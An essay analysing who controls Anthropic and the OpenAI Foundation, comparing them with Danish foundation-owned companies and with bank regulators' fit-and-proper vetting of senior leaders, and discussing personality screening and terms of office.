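Anthropic's October filing describes five classes of share, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
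| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The general vote decides the other three board seats and most shareholder proposals. Because the founders' power comes from the Class F share, selling or giving away their ordinary shares doesn't weaken it. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give up 98% of their shares and still have a say. The founders got this power only when the company prepared to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it.

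The founders can use the share only if most of those remaining agree. Otherwise, its votes usually follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and ordinary investors would decide who fills the three seats. Ten years after the public offering, the founders can choose to give up their control, even if enough of them remain to keep it.

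The trust has less control over its four seats than the table suggests. One seat belongs to a "designated" director. When the trustees choose this director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes this rule. The trustees can therefore be sure of choosing only three directors, the same number as the founders, and the employees may decide who gets the seventh seat.

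### Who would win a dispute over the chief executive?

The trustees can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive themselves. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the directors they choose, who may not agree with them. In late October these directors were Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and the fourth seat the trustees fill was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

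Suppose the trustees want to replace Dario Amodei and the three directors outside their control want to keep him. The table shows how the vote might go.

| Situation | Votes to dismiss | Votes to keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors are in place and agree | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| One seat is empty, but the chief executive doesn't vote on his own job | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
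| All seats are filled, but one of the trust's directors disagrees | 3 | 4 | Stays |

The chief executive normally breaks ties. According to loops, the charter that applied before the public offering made an exception for conflicts of interest. That exception wouldn't help the trustees in the second case, because dismissing the chief executive needs a majority, so a tied vote leaves him in place. An empty seat could therefore save his job, so the trustees have good reason not to leave one empty for months.

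With a full board, the trustees need all four of their directors to agree. If each director had an 80% chance of supporting a justified dismissal, and they decided independently, all four would support it only 41% of the time. At 90%, the figure is 66%. In practice they would discuss it first and have much the same evidence, so they would agree more often. Good evidence might also persuade Razavi.

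If a director refused to cooperate, the trustees could replace them, but this would take time and probably expose the trustees' plan. Replacing the designated director might also require winning the employees' vote. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee that can call such a vote, although she would need the committee to agree. Merely supporting the chief executive isn't misconduct, so the trustees couldn't easily avoid the vote by alleging it.

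Employees know the company much better than a part-time trustee does, and many of them joined because they worry about AI. But they also own shares and work for the person whose job is at stake. OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal version of that power. A secret ballot is probably better than a mass threat to resign, because employees can safely disagree with their colleagues.

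The founders might also disagree with one another. If four of the seven sided with the trustees, they could use the Class F share to replace the three directors they elect, and the chief executive would have little protection left. But the founders have worked together for years, and most would probably support him unless there were a serious scandal.

The trustees would therefore probably win if they had filled all their seats, chosen directors who shared their concerns and kept the employees' trust. They would probably lose if they discovered the problem late and had to change the board first. The most important thing they do is choose directors in ordinary times, when they aren't rushed, because a crisis may leave too little time to replace a director who isn't willing to act.

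### Changing or ending the trust

The trust's designers expected to make mistakes, so they let a large majority of shareholders change the trust. They explained in their 2023 account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

凤凰网 reports that after the founders' control ends, the trust will continue until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until the trustees withdraw with the board's approval. Holders of slightly more than 15% could therefore block a vote to end the trust. Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company and more than a tenth of the voting shares, since Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no votes. At present they would need only a few allies to do this. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and need many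 more allies.

The threshold would be very hard to reach in a company with many small investors. If it counts all shares and the holders of a tenth of them don't vote, the holders of 94% of the rest would have to agree. Investors would therefore find it equally difficult to remove the trust whether it had become useless or was simply costing them money.

The other route is easier, because trustees who no longer cared about the trust's purpose could withdraw with the agreement of a board they had mostly chosen themselves. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules even if the Class T share passed to somebody who wasn't committed to the company's mission. But those rules give directors wide discretion, so the rules are a weak safeguard if the new owner chooses people who care mainly about profit.

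The trustees also need to know when to act. loops found that the earlier charter entitled them to advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This would let them object through their directors if somebody tried to sell the company or its most powerful technology. Ordinary releases are different from these transfers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees advise management on major decisions, so they may well hear of a risky release beforehand, but they would be relying on management to tell them, which is not ideal if management is the problem.

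### Are the trustees right for the job?

Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the areas in which the trustees should have expertise, but none of the four serving in October 2026 had made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair.

The trustees' backgrounds suit them quite well to choosing directors. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was a managing director of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good, so he has experience judging evidence in fields other than his own. Ben Bernanke ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make unpopular technical decisions quickly. Christopher Stubbs shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up and was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist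 Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Richard Fontaine, who once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, knows more than most people about how governments might misuse AI.

The gap matters more when the trustees have to decide whether a director has failed. Suppose Anthropic releases a model after weak tests and nothing bad happens. A specialist might see that the company was lucky, but a trustee who relied on management's summary probably wouldn't. The trustees could ask outside experts, but only if they realised there was something to ask about.

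The directors they have chosen don't fill this gap. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell was previously chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan's experience is closer to the job, since a drug company has to prove to regulators that a product is safe before selling it. An AI researcher from outside the company would be a sensible choice for the empty seat.

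Anthropic's announcements suggest one reason for the trustees' backgrounds. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said his judgment would make the company better at anticipating AI's effects on workers and the economy. Shah welcomed Fontaine for his help in guiding Anthropic through questions of national security. These are good reasons to appoint an adviser, but weaker reasons to appoint someone whose main power is to replace directors when the company is behaving badly. Anthropic also calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but that role requires trustees to know what the company is doing and be willing to stop it, whereas an adviser needs to know about AI's effects on the world.

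### Are they independent?

The best argument for the trust is that its members have no shares in the company and good reputations outside it. Someone like Bernanke doesn't need the trustees' fee or the prestige, and newspapers around the world would report it if he resigned in protest, which gives the trustees some influence beyond their votes. However, famous people tend to be busy, and they may add more to a body's reputation than to its review of test results.

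Stokel-Walker quotes Frazier's description of the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both could easily be true, because founders who care about safety would look for trustees who share their aims, and such trustees may find it hard to believe that the founders have gone wrong.

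The rule against owning shares also doesn't stop a trustee from hoping for a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Future trustees now know that they might get a senior job there too, and that annoying the company's executives would make this less likely. That is a problem even though Cuéllar may have been an excellent and independent trustee, and the company was hiring someone whose abilities it knew. Making trustees wait a year or two after leaving the trust before they can join the company would largely solve it, and wouldn't put off many candidates who already have successful careers elsewhere.

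Critics such as loops have also complained that the trust agreement is secret, and it is hard to think of a good reason for this. The agreement presumably contains no technical secrets, and a trust that is supposed to reassure the public can't do so if outsiders don't know what it can do.

The longer-term worry is that a self-perpetuating body may drift. Trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", and even a little influence could add up. Suppose all five trustees start out independent of the company. Whenever a random trustee leaves, the company has a one-in-five chance of getting a friend appointed. Otherwise the remaining trustees choose somebody like one of themselves, picked at random. The expected share of independent trustees after *n* appointments is then

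(1 − 0.2/5)ⁿ = 0.96ⁿ

The expected share of independent trustees falls to 66% after ten appointments and to half after 17. The trustees made four appointments in roughly their first three years, so ten would take about eight years at that rate. The one-in-five chance is invented, and the model may overstate the decline, because a majority of independent trustees might recognise the company's friends and refuse to appoint them. But nothing in the model restores lost independence, so the expected share keeps falling however small the company's influence is.

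An outside body with the right to make some of the appointments would provide such a push. If it filled one vacancy in five with somebody independent, and the company still got the person it wanted in another one in five, the expected share of independent members would settle at half instead of falling towards zero. Outside appointments carry risks, especially if a politician makes them, but they can make a difference without filling most of the seats.

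### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler on paper. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and employees cannot block these decisions by a vote. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it could replace the directors who disagreed. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so Foundation directors who challenged the company's board would mostly be challenging themselves.

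The state attorneys general knew about this problem when they negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general published that October included these:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company, and its chair can't be a director of the company.
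- The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who don't sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to how the company is governed.

The first condition is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. A court might struggle to tell whether a director had secretly considered the share price. Still, nobody can argue that delaying a release would be unfair to investors, which probably helps a director who wants a delay.

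Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the committee can hold back a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release themselves. They would have to find directors willing to stop it, and might have to replace some directors first.

However, OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval for every model. Under the company's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to change that decision, so if its members are unsure, busy or badly informed, the release goes ahead. If the committee had to agree in advance, management would have to convince it first, but this would also slow down many harmless releases.

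The Foundation's board decides who sits on the committee. If the committee blocked a very profitable model, a majority of that board, all of them also directors of the company, could vote to replace its members. This isn't likely to happen openly, because it would attract a lot of attention and the attorneys general might intervene, but committee members may still prefer to avoid the fight. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She still told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

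### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about a month before the deadline for having two directors who don't sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was already one. The Foundation could have met the condition with almost anybody, so it deserves credit for choosing one of the best-known AI safety researchers. Appointing a third or fourth such director would be more impressive, because the condition doesn't require it.

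Christiano's background suits the committee very well. He led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, and he helped develop the method of training models on human judgments of their answers. He later led safety work at the US government's testing centre, so he has seen the evidence on dangerous models both from inside a lab and as a tester. Kolter is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, so the committee has at least two members who can read a technical report and notice what it omits.

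Christiano's history with OpenAI could make him too sympathetic to former colleagues, though he has spent years publicly warning about the risks of the technology they build. As an observer on the company's board, he can hear what the directors are planning and ask awkward questions, but he can't vote. One advantage of this role is that he has no duty to the company's shareholders and won't have to judge decisions he took part in.

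Anthropic's trustees are more separate from its management than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are from OpenAI's, but the trustees have less technical knowledge than OpenAI's committee and no direct way to stop a release. OpenAI's committee has the technical knowledge and can stop a release, but most members of the board it belongs to are also directors of the company.

A paper described in Fortune (2026) is more sceptical of both, arguing that the "guardians" of a company's mission can harm investors and the mission itself. Its main example is the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023. He returned, and the directors who worried most about safety left. This is a good reason for guardians to plan carefully before using their powers, but a weaker argument against having them, because a company without guardians would have had nobody to act on such worries.

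### Danish foundation-owned companies

AI companies have had trusts and foundations above them for only a few years, but Danish companies have had them for much longer. J.C. Jacobsen, who founded the brewer Carlsberg, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery. Foundations now control many of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder typically gives the shares permanently to a foundation, which has no owner. The foundation's board votes the shares and spends the dividends on causes such as research.

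Research reviewed in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable on average as companies with ordinary investors. Economists might expect them to do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company succeeds. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found little sign of decline in Danish data. Foundations kept their shares for longer than other owners, and their companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often.

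Selection probably explains some of this. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already successful and likely to last, and a company that borrows little can survive longer under any owner. The studies also measured how well the companies did, not whether they harmed other people. But they suggest that a board with no personal stake can look after a large company for decades without ruining it.

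The lower turnover of managers could be good or bad. A foundation can give a chief executive time for a project that takes ten years to become profitable, when impatient shareholders would have dismissed them after two, but it may also keep a poor one for too long. At an AI lab, patience with slow profits is useful, but patience with a chief executive who hides safety problems is dangerous, and either could produce the same turnover figures.

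Hansmann and Thomsen's main result, which is more useful for judging the AI companies, is that foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board and management were more separate from the company's. They suggest that a more distant board judges the company by its results, as an owner would, and that a board closely involved in running the company loses that perspective. The finding is a correlation, and a company that runs smoothly may need less attention from its foundation. Still, the finding counts against OpenAI's defence of its overlapping boards. Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, which is closer to the arrangement associated with good results in Denmark.

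A foundation can use its power over a company when it wants to, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in October 2025. It has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes, so its economic stake is close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26%. After the company's share price had fallen sharply, the foundation wanted to change the board faster than the directors did, and they could do very little to stop it. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair of the company's board. But the foundation was acting on a commercial problem that anyone could see in the share price. It also ended up closer to the company than before, whereas Hansmann and Thomsen's result implies that it should be more distant.

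Danish foundations also have more outside supervision than Anthropic's trust. A public authority oversees them and can dismiss board members who fail in their duties, much as the attorneys general can intervene at the OpenAI Foundation. Their boards need not choose their own successors, either. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's directors from its own members. The brewery's managers have no say, and the directors cannot fill seats on their own. A scientific academy would be better suited to choosing overseers for an AI company than for a brewer, provided its members had not all taken research money from the company.

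## Checking candidates' honesty before they take office

A minister, a board or a scientific academy can choose badly because a dishonest candidate seemed honest. Selectors in most fields use similar checks to guard against this. They search candidates' records, talk to former colleagues, hold interviews and ask candidates to disclose their interests. They sometimes set written tests, and may start the person they choose on probation. Much of the evidence on these checks concerns ordinary staff rather than leaders, and measures job performance rather than whether people lie or steal.

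### Disclosure and records

Candidates use a disclosure form to list their shares, debts, other jobs and the interests of close relatives. The form is mainly for revealing conflicts of interest, but it is also a small test of honesty if candidates fill it in before anyone searches the records. A candidate who leaves out a lawsuit may have forgotten it or hoped nobody would look. Volunteering something embarrassing is evidence of candour, though weaker if the candidate knew the search would find it.

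Past misconduct predicts future misconduct fairly well. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7 percent of financial advisers in the United States had a record of misconduct, and about a third of these had offended more than once. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

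If 7% of advisers carry five times the average risk, they account for about 35% of new misconduct, and the other 65% comes from advisers whom a records search would pass. A firm that hired only advisers with clean records would have about 30% less misconduct than average, which is a worthwhile reduction. Customers and regulators may watch known offenders more closely, which would exaggerate the difference in risk. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and other firms then hired some of them despite their records.

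There is less evidence on senior leaders than on ordinary staff like these advisers, but it suggests the same pattern. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Owning luxury goods did not predict fraud by the executive, although chief executives with expensive tastes ran companies with looser controls. Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*, which describes a 2011 draft, puts the probability of fraud about 120% higher under a chief executive with a legal record. If the probability were 9% under a chief executive with a clean record (an invented figure), it would be about 20% under one with a legal record. Four out of five chief executives with a record would still run companies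 free of fraud, so a record justifies further questions but not automatic rejection.

A background search finds less in AI than in finance, because no regulator has kept disciplinary files on the people who run labs. It can still turn up court cases, bankruptcies and dismissals. The European Central Bank, which approves the directors of the largest euro-area banks, asks whether a candidate has been dismissed from a position of trust or asked to resign from one (*Guide to fit and proper assessments*, 2021). Sam Altman would have to report his 2023 dismissal from OpenAI if he were asked a similar question. OpenAI's board said at the time that he had not been consistently candid with it, and a law firm's later review concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. A regulator would need to hear both accounts before deciding how much the episode mattered.

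### References and interviews

Ordinary references are weak evidence because candidates choose people who like them, and former employers worry about being sued. In a structured reference, the selector chooses whom to ask and asks each person the same specific questions. For an AI post, it would make sense to include a former subordinate and a former supervisor, and to ask both about a time when the candidate had bad news to report. There is little good evidence on how well even structured references predict dishonesty in leaders.

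Former colleagues must also be free to talk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. A selector who heard no complaints from such people would have learned very little. Britain handles this better in banking, where former employers must give a reference that covers the previous six years and includes disciplinary findings, and must correct it if they later discover serious misconduct.

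In a structured interview, the panel asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. Questions often begin with "tell me about a time when", because what people did is usually better evidence than what they say they would do. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) restates the results of their large 2022 review of how well different methods predict job performance. The table gives each method's average correlation with job performance and the level that the correlation exceeds in about nine settings out of ten.

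| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Sample of the actual work | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

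Most of these figures are lower than psychologists' earlier estimates. Employers usually reject the weakest applicants, so the people they hire vary less than the applicants did, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Earlier reviews raised their estimates to allow for this. But about 80% of the studies tested people who were already in the job, and employers had rarely used the test in question to hire them, so Sackett and colleagues argue that the adjustment was often far too large. Some other psychologists think the new figures now understate the value of ability tests.

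The structured interview has the highest correlation, 0.42, which is more than twice that of an ordinary conversation and close to the 0.4 in the earlier example of choosing from ten candidates. But these correlations are with job performance, mostly among ordinary employees. A structured interview could be good at finding people who will do the job well and still be poor at finding liars, since a practised liar can prepare a convincing story about admitting a mistake. Holding the interview after collecting references helps, because the panel can then ask about the same events and compare the two accounts.

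### Written tests

Some integrity tests include direct questions about theft and rule-breaking, while others measure traits such as dependability. Their average correlation with job performance is a respectable 0.31, but it varies more between settings than that of any other method in the table. Their correlation with misconduct tends to be strong when researchers ask employees what they have done and much weaker when they use employers' records, probably because people who admit to bad behaviour on one questionnaire also admit to it on another.

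Direct questions also failed in the Indian dice experiment. The dice game worked better, but a selector couldn't rely on it for long because candidates would learn to report honest totals. A candidate for chief executive would also have more to gain from faking than the students and nurses in that experiment, and could hire a coach.

Combining selection methods helps predict performance. Sackett and colleagues examined every combination of up to five common methods, including interviews, integrity tests and ability tests, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.47. For a technical post on a safety committee, it seems best to combine a structured interview with a sample of the work, and to treat any integrity test as a minor extra.

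### Probation

Probation lets the selector watch how somebody behaves in the job instead of predicting it. *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment* (Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, 2026) describes draft European rules that recommend probation for finance chiefs and heads of control functions at banks. If the regulator later finds the person unsuitable, the bank can remove them easily.

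But people on probation know they are being watched, so they have much the same reason to behave as a Brazilian mayor hoping for re-election. The trial may also be too short to test them. If a serious temptation comes up in 2% of months, a six-month trial has only an 11% chance of including one. A chief executive could do a lot of harm during the trial, so probation suits a head of testing or a committee member better.

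### What an imperfect check achieves

Suppose 5% of candidates would abuse a post, and a check catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, the check flags 30 of the 50 who would abuse the post and 95 of the 950 who would not. Only 24% of the people flagged (30 of 125) would abuse the post. Among the 875 who pass, 20 would abuse it, so the risk falls from 5% to 2.3%.

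For a board of seven directors chosen independently, the chance of at least one bad choice falls from 30% to 15%:

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%

1 − 0.977⁷ = 15%

That is a large benefit from a mediocre check. The table shows the effect of adding a second check of the same quality, assuming that the two checks' errors are unrelated.

| Rule for rejecting a candidate | Share of flagged people who are real cases | Risk among those who pass | Chance of a bad choice among seven |
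|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 5% | 30% |
| One check flags them | 24% | 2.3% | 15% |
| Either of two checks flags them | 19% | 1.0% | 7% |
| Both checks flag them | 65% | 3.3% | 21% |

Rejecting anyone whom either check flags gives the safest board but turns away 19% of honest candidates. That may be acceptable for a post with many good applicants, but it is less acceptable when conflict rules have already shrunk the pool. Rejecting only people whom both checks flag is fairer to candidates but lets in more dishonest ones. A sensible compromise is to treat the first flag as a reason to investigate further.

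A second check adds less if it tends to be wrong about the same people as the first. Someone who can charm an interview panel may also have charmed former colleagues. A records search is less likely to make the same mistakes as an interview. The honesty of the seven directors may not be independent either, because one dishonest director might help choose another.

### How Britain approves bank managers

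Britain has applied its current rules on senior managers to banks since 2016. A bank must satisfy itself that a candidate is suitable and then apply to the regulators before the person starts. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The bank also submits a statement of what the person will be responsible for, so that the regulators know whom to ask if something goes wrong. The bank must reassess the person at least once a year.

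The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) alone decides on applications for senior managers at firms that only it supervises. For the large banks, it shares the decision with the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. The FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* show 5,303 closed applications for senior managers over the year, excluding those for the large banks. The median decision in the first quarter took 38 days, according to the FCA. These quarterly tables don't give the number of refusals. The FCA's *Authorisations and operational efficiency*, which covers all kinds of application, reports only that most succeed and that applicants withdraw more often than the FCA refuses them.

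A low refusal rate may mean that firms have stopped proposing bad candidates because they expect a refusal, or that the regulator is too lenient. Two well-known cases suggest that leniency, or at least ignorance, has sometimes been a problem. In the first, the FCA's predecessor approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. After the bank got into serious trouble in 2013, he told a parliamentary committee that it had about £3 billion of assets, when it had £47 billion. An interviewer could easily have asked him about the bank's assets before he was approved.

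The second case is more relevant to integrity. Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in 2015 with the regulators' approval. In 2018 they fined him for trying to identify a whistleblower but let him keep his job. The FCA later found that he had recklessly allowed Barclays to send it a misleading letter in 2019 about how close he had been to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on his holding senior posts in finance. No check in 2015 could have caught that letter, but the regulators had a warning in 2018. Both men took office before the present rules began, so these cases are better evidence about approving leaders in general than about those rules.

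### How the European Central Bank does it

The European Central Bank directly supervises 112 banks and assesses everyone who joins their boards. It has five criteria: experience; reputation; conflicts of interest and independence of mind; enough time for the job; and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. A small savings bank can meet the standard for experience with a training plan, but the standard for reputation is the same for every bank.

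Candidates count as having a good reputation unless there are objective grounds to think otherwise. If the ECB finds an old investigation or court case, it considers how far the case went, how closely the candidate was involved and how they have behaved since. It also asks what the candidate did to prevent the wrongdoing, whether they could have done more, and what they learned. Findings that didn't lead to prison normally stop counting against someone after five years. New chief executives and chairs at the main banks must normally attend an interview. If doubts remain, the ECB can hold a second interview limited to them.

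The ECB reports in its annual review that banks submitted 1,672 cases in 2025. It had concerns in about 41% of its assessments but attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to only about 9% of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 candidates, equal to nearly 2% of the year's cases, usually after the ECB had signalled that it might reject them. This is close to the compromise described above, in which checks flag many candidates but few fail. The most common concerns were about candidates' time, experience and conflicts of interest. Dishonesty may be rare among these candidates, or the ECB may find it harder to detect than a lack of time.

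Faella, Scheins and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the SSM's fitness and propriety work for banks' performance*, found that between 2014 and 2023, banks performed worse after appointing people about whom supervisors had concerns. The effect came from cases serious enough for supervisors to impose extra requirements. This is some of the best evidence on senior leaders, and it suggests that supervisors' concerns have some basis. But the ECB published this study of its own work, banks already in trouble may attract weaker candidates, and the study measured banks' performance rather than candidates' honesty.

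The European system has several known weaknesses:

- In some countries directors can start work before the ECB has decided. The average assessment took 113 days in 2025, so an unsuitable director could serve for almost four months. Under new rules, large banks in these countries must apply at least 30 working days before their executives or chair take office, according to Huertas and colleagues.
- Banks must report new facts about their directors at once, but in 2021 the ECB learned of most such facts from other sources.
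- The ECB has no power to investigate money laundering and depends on other authorities for the facts.
- A candidate with a bad record in one country could hope that supervisors elsewhere wouldn't hear of it. JD Supra's *ESAs publish guidelines on exchange of information relevant to fit and proper* describes a shared database of assessments, which European supervisors began to use for individuals in 2025.

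### Would this work for AI labs?

No jurisdiction appears to test the leaders of AI labs in this way. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI put duties on companies, but neither requires a regulator to approve the people in charge. The draft European guidelines would require bank directors to have an appropriate understanding of the AI their bank uses, but the people who run the company that built it don't need a regulator's approval.

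Some existing rules come close. A company selling shares to the public in the United States must disclose certain convictions, bankruptcies and similar proceedings involving its directors over the past ten years, but investors decide for themselves whether these matter. Companies that handle classified American contracts need security clearances for some of their senior managers, which involve a thorough look at each person's past. But the clearances are meant to protect secrets, not to find out whether someone would release a dangerous model.

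A fit-and-proper test for labs would be a fairly small task for a regulator. If each of ten leading labs had ten directors, the regulator would have 100 people to assess at first and perhaps 20 a year after that, compared with the ECB's 1,672 cases. It could interview all of them and spend far longer on each. Founders are a harder problem because they are already in office. Banking rules offer a partial answer. The ECB can reassess sitting directors when new facts emerge, and can remove them. It also assesses people who acquire large stakes in banks, and in 2025 three such applicants withdrew after a negative assessment. A similar rule could cover anyone who controls a lab through supervoting shares.

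The main danger is political misuse. An administration in a dispute with a lab could use a power to approve candidates to keep out people connected with that lab, much as Collin Burns lost his post at the US testing centre. European rules offer some protection. The ECB must have objective grounds for doubting a candidate's reputation, and must normally give the candidate and the bank at least two weeks to respond before deciding against them. An AI regulator would need the same limits, and candidates would need a right of appeal to a court. Even then, a long investigation could keep an innocent candidate out of a post for months.

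### Screening for malevolent traits

The most ambitious proposal is to screen candidates' personalities. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four overlapping traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance. Psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. These traits come in degrees, and the proposal is aimed at people with extreme levels of at least some of them.

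Althaus and Baumann point to dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who seem to have had such traits and caused enormous harm. People with these traits often want power and may be unusually good at getting it. If they ran a project to build very powerful AI, they would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that candidates can't manipulate, and want the people who fill posts such as head of government or chief executive to use them. They accept that political instability and extreme ideologies also help explain past atrocities, and that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm.

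No reliable test of candidates' honesty exists yet. Current measures rely mostly on questionnaires and interviews, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Psychologists have also studied psychopaths largely in prisons, where they meet the impulsive and violent ones, while the most dangerous candidates for high office are likely to be charming and self-controlled. Asking former colleagues makes lying harder, but the candidate may have deceived or bribed them too. Brain scans might eventually help, although a scan that worked on prisoners might fail on successful executives.

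A government could also declare its opponents psychopaths. This is a more serious problem than the misuse of a records search, because a candidate can produce documents to show that a conviction never happened but would struggle to prove that they lack a personality trait. Althaus and Baumann raise this objection themselves, and acknowledge that it may be unfair to reject people for traits they can't change instead of for what they have done.

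The rarer a trait is, the larger the share of people a test flags wrongly among all those it flags. Suppose one candidate in 100 has these traits to an extreme degree, and a test is as good as the check in the earlier example. Fewer than 6% of the people it flags would be real cases. If the test caught only 20% of real cases, because the cleverest ones fool it, the figure would be about 2%. Publicly rejecting someone as malevolent on that evidence would be indefensible. Althaus and Baumann reply that people accept intrusive checks when the stakes are high, as they do for top-secret security clearances, and that a good test would be useful even if only a few institutions adopted it. That seems right about a good test, and research to develop one looks worthwhile. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended",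 partly because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

Until a better test exists, selectors can look for the behavior these traits lead to. A manipulative executive has probably told different people different things, and a vindictive one has probably punished someone for raising a problem. Former subordinates are most likely to know, and selectors can compare their accounts with documents from the time.

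## Terms of office, removal and succession

Some bad candidates will pass even careful checks, so somebody needs the power to remove them. But that power can also be used to remove good appointees. Suppose a commission picks an independent-minded regulator four times in five and a compliant one otherwise. If everyone serves five years, an independent person holds the post 80% of the time. Now suppose a president can dismiss the independent ones after a year and keep the compliant ones for all five. The average appointment then produces 0.8 years under an independent regulator (0.8 × 1) and one year under a compliant one (0.2 × 5), so an independent person holds the post only 44% of the time. To get back to 80%, the commission would have to pick independent people about 95% of the time, which is more accurate than any known assessment can reliably be.

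### Kinds of tenure

Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fixed 14-year terms. The seven seats have staggered terms, with one ending every two years. A president who waits for terms to expire can therefore fill two seats in four years and a majority only after eight. Early resignations speed this up.

A renewable term lets the selector keep a good official, but it also gives the official a reason to please the selector as the term runs out. A single long term avoids that problem, but it also removes reappointment as a reward for good work. Brazil's second-term mayors lack a similar reward because they cannot run for a third consecutive term.

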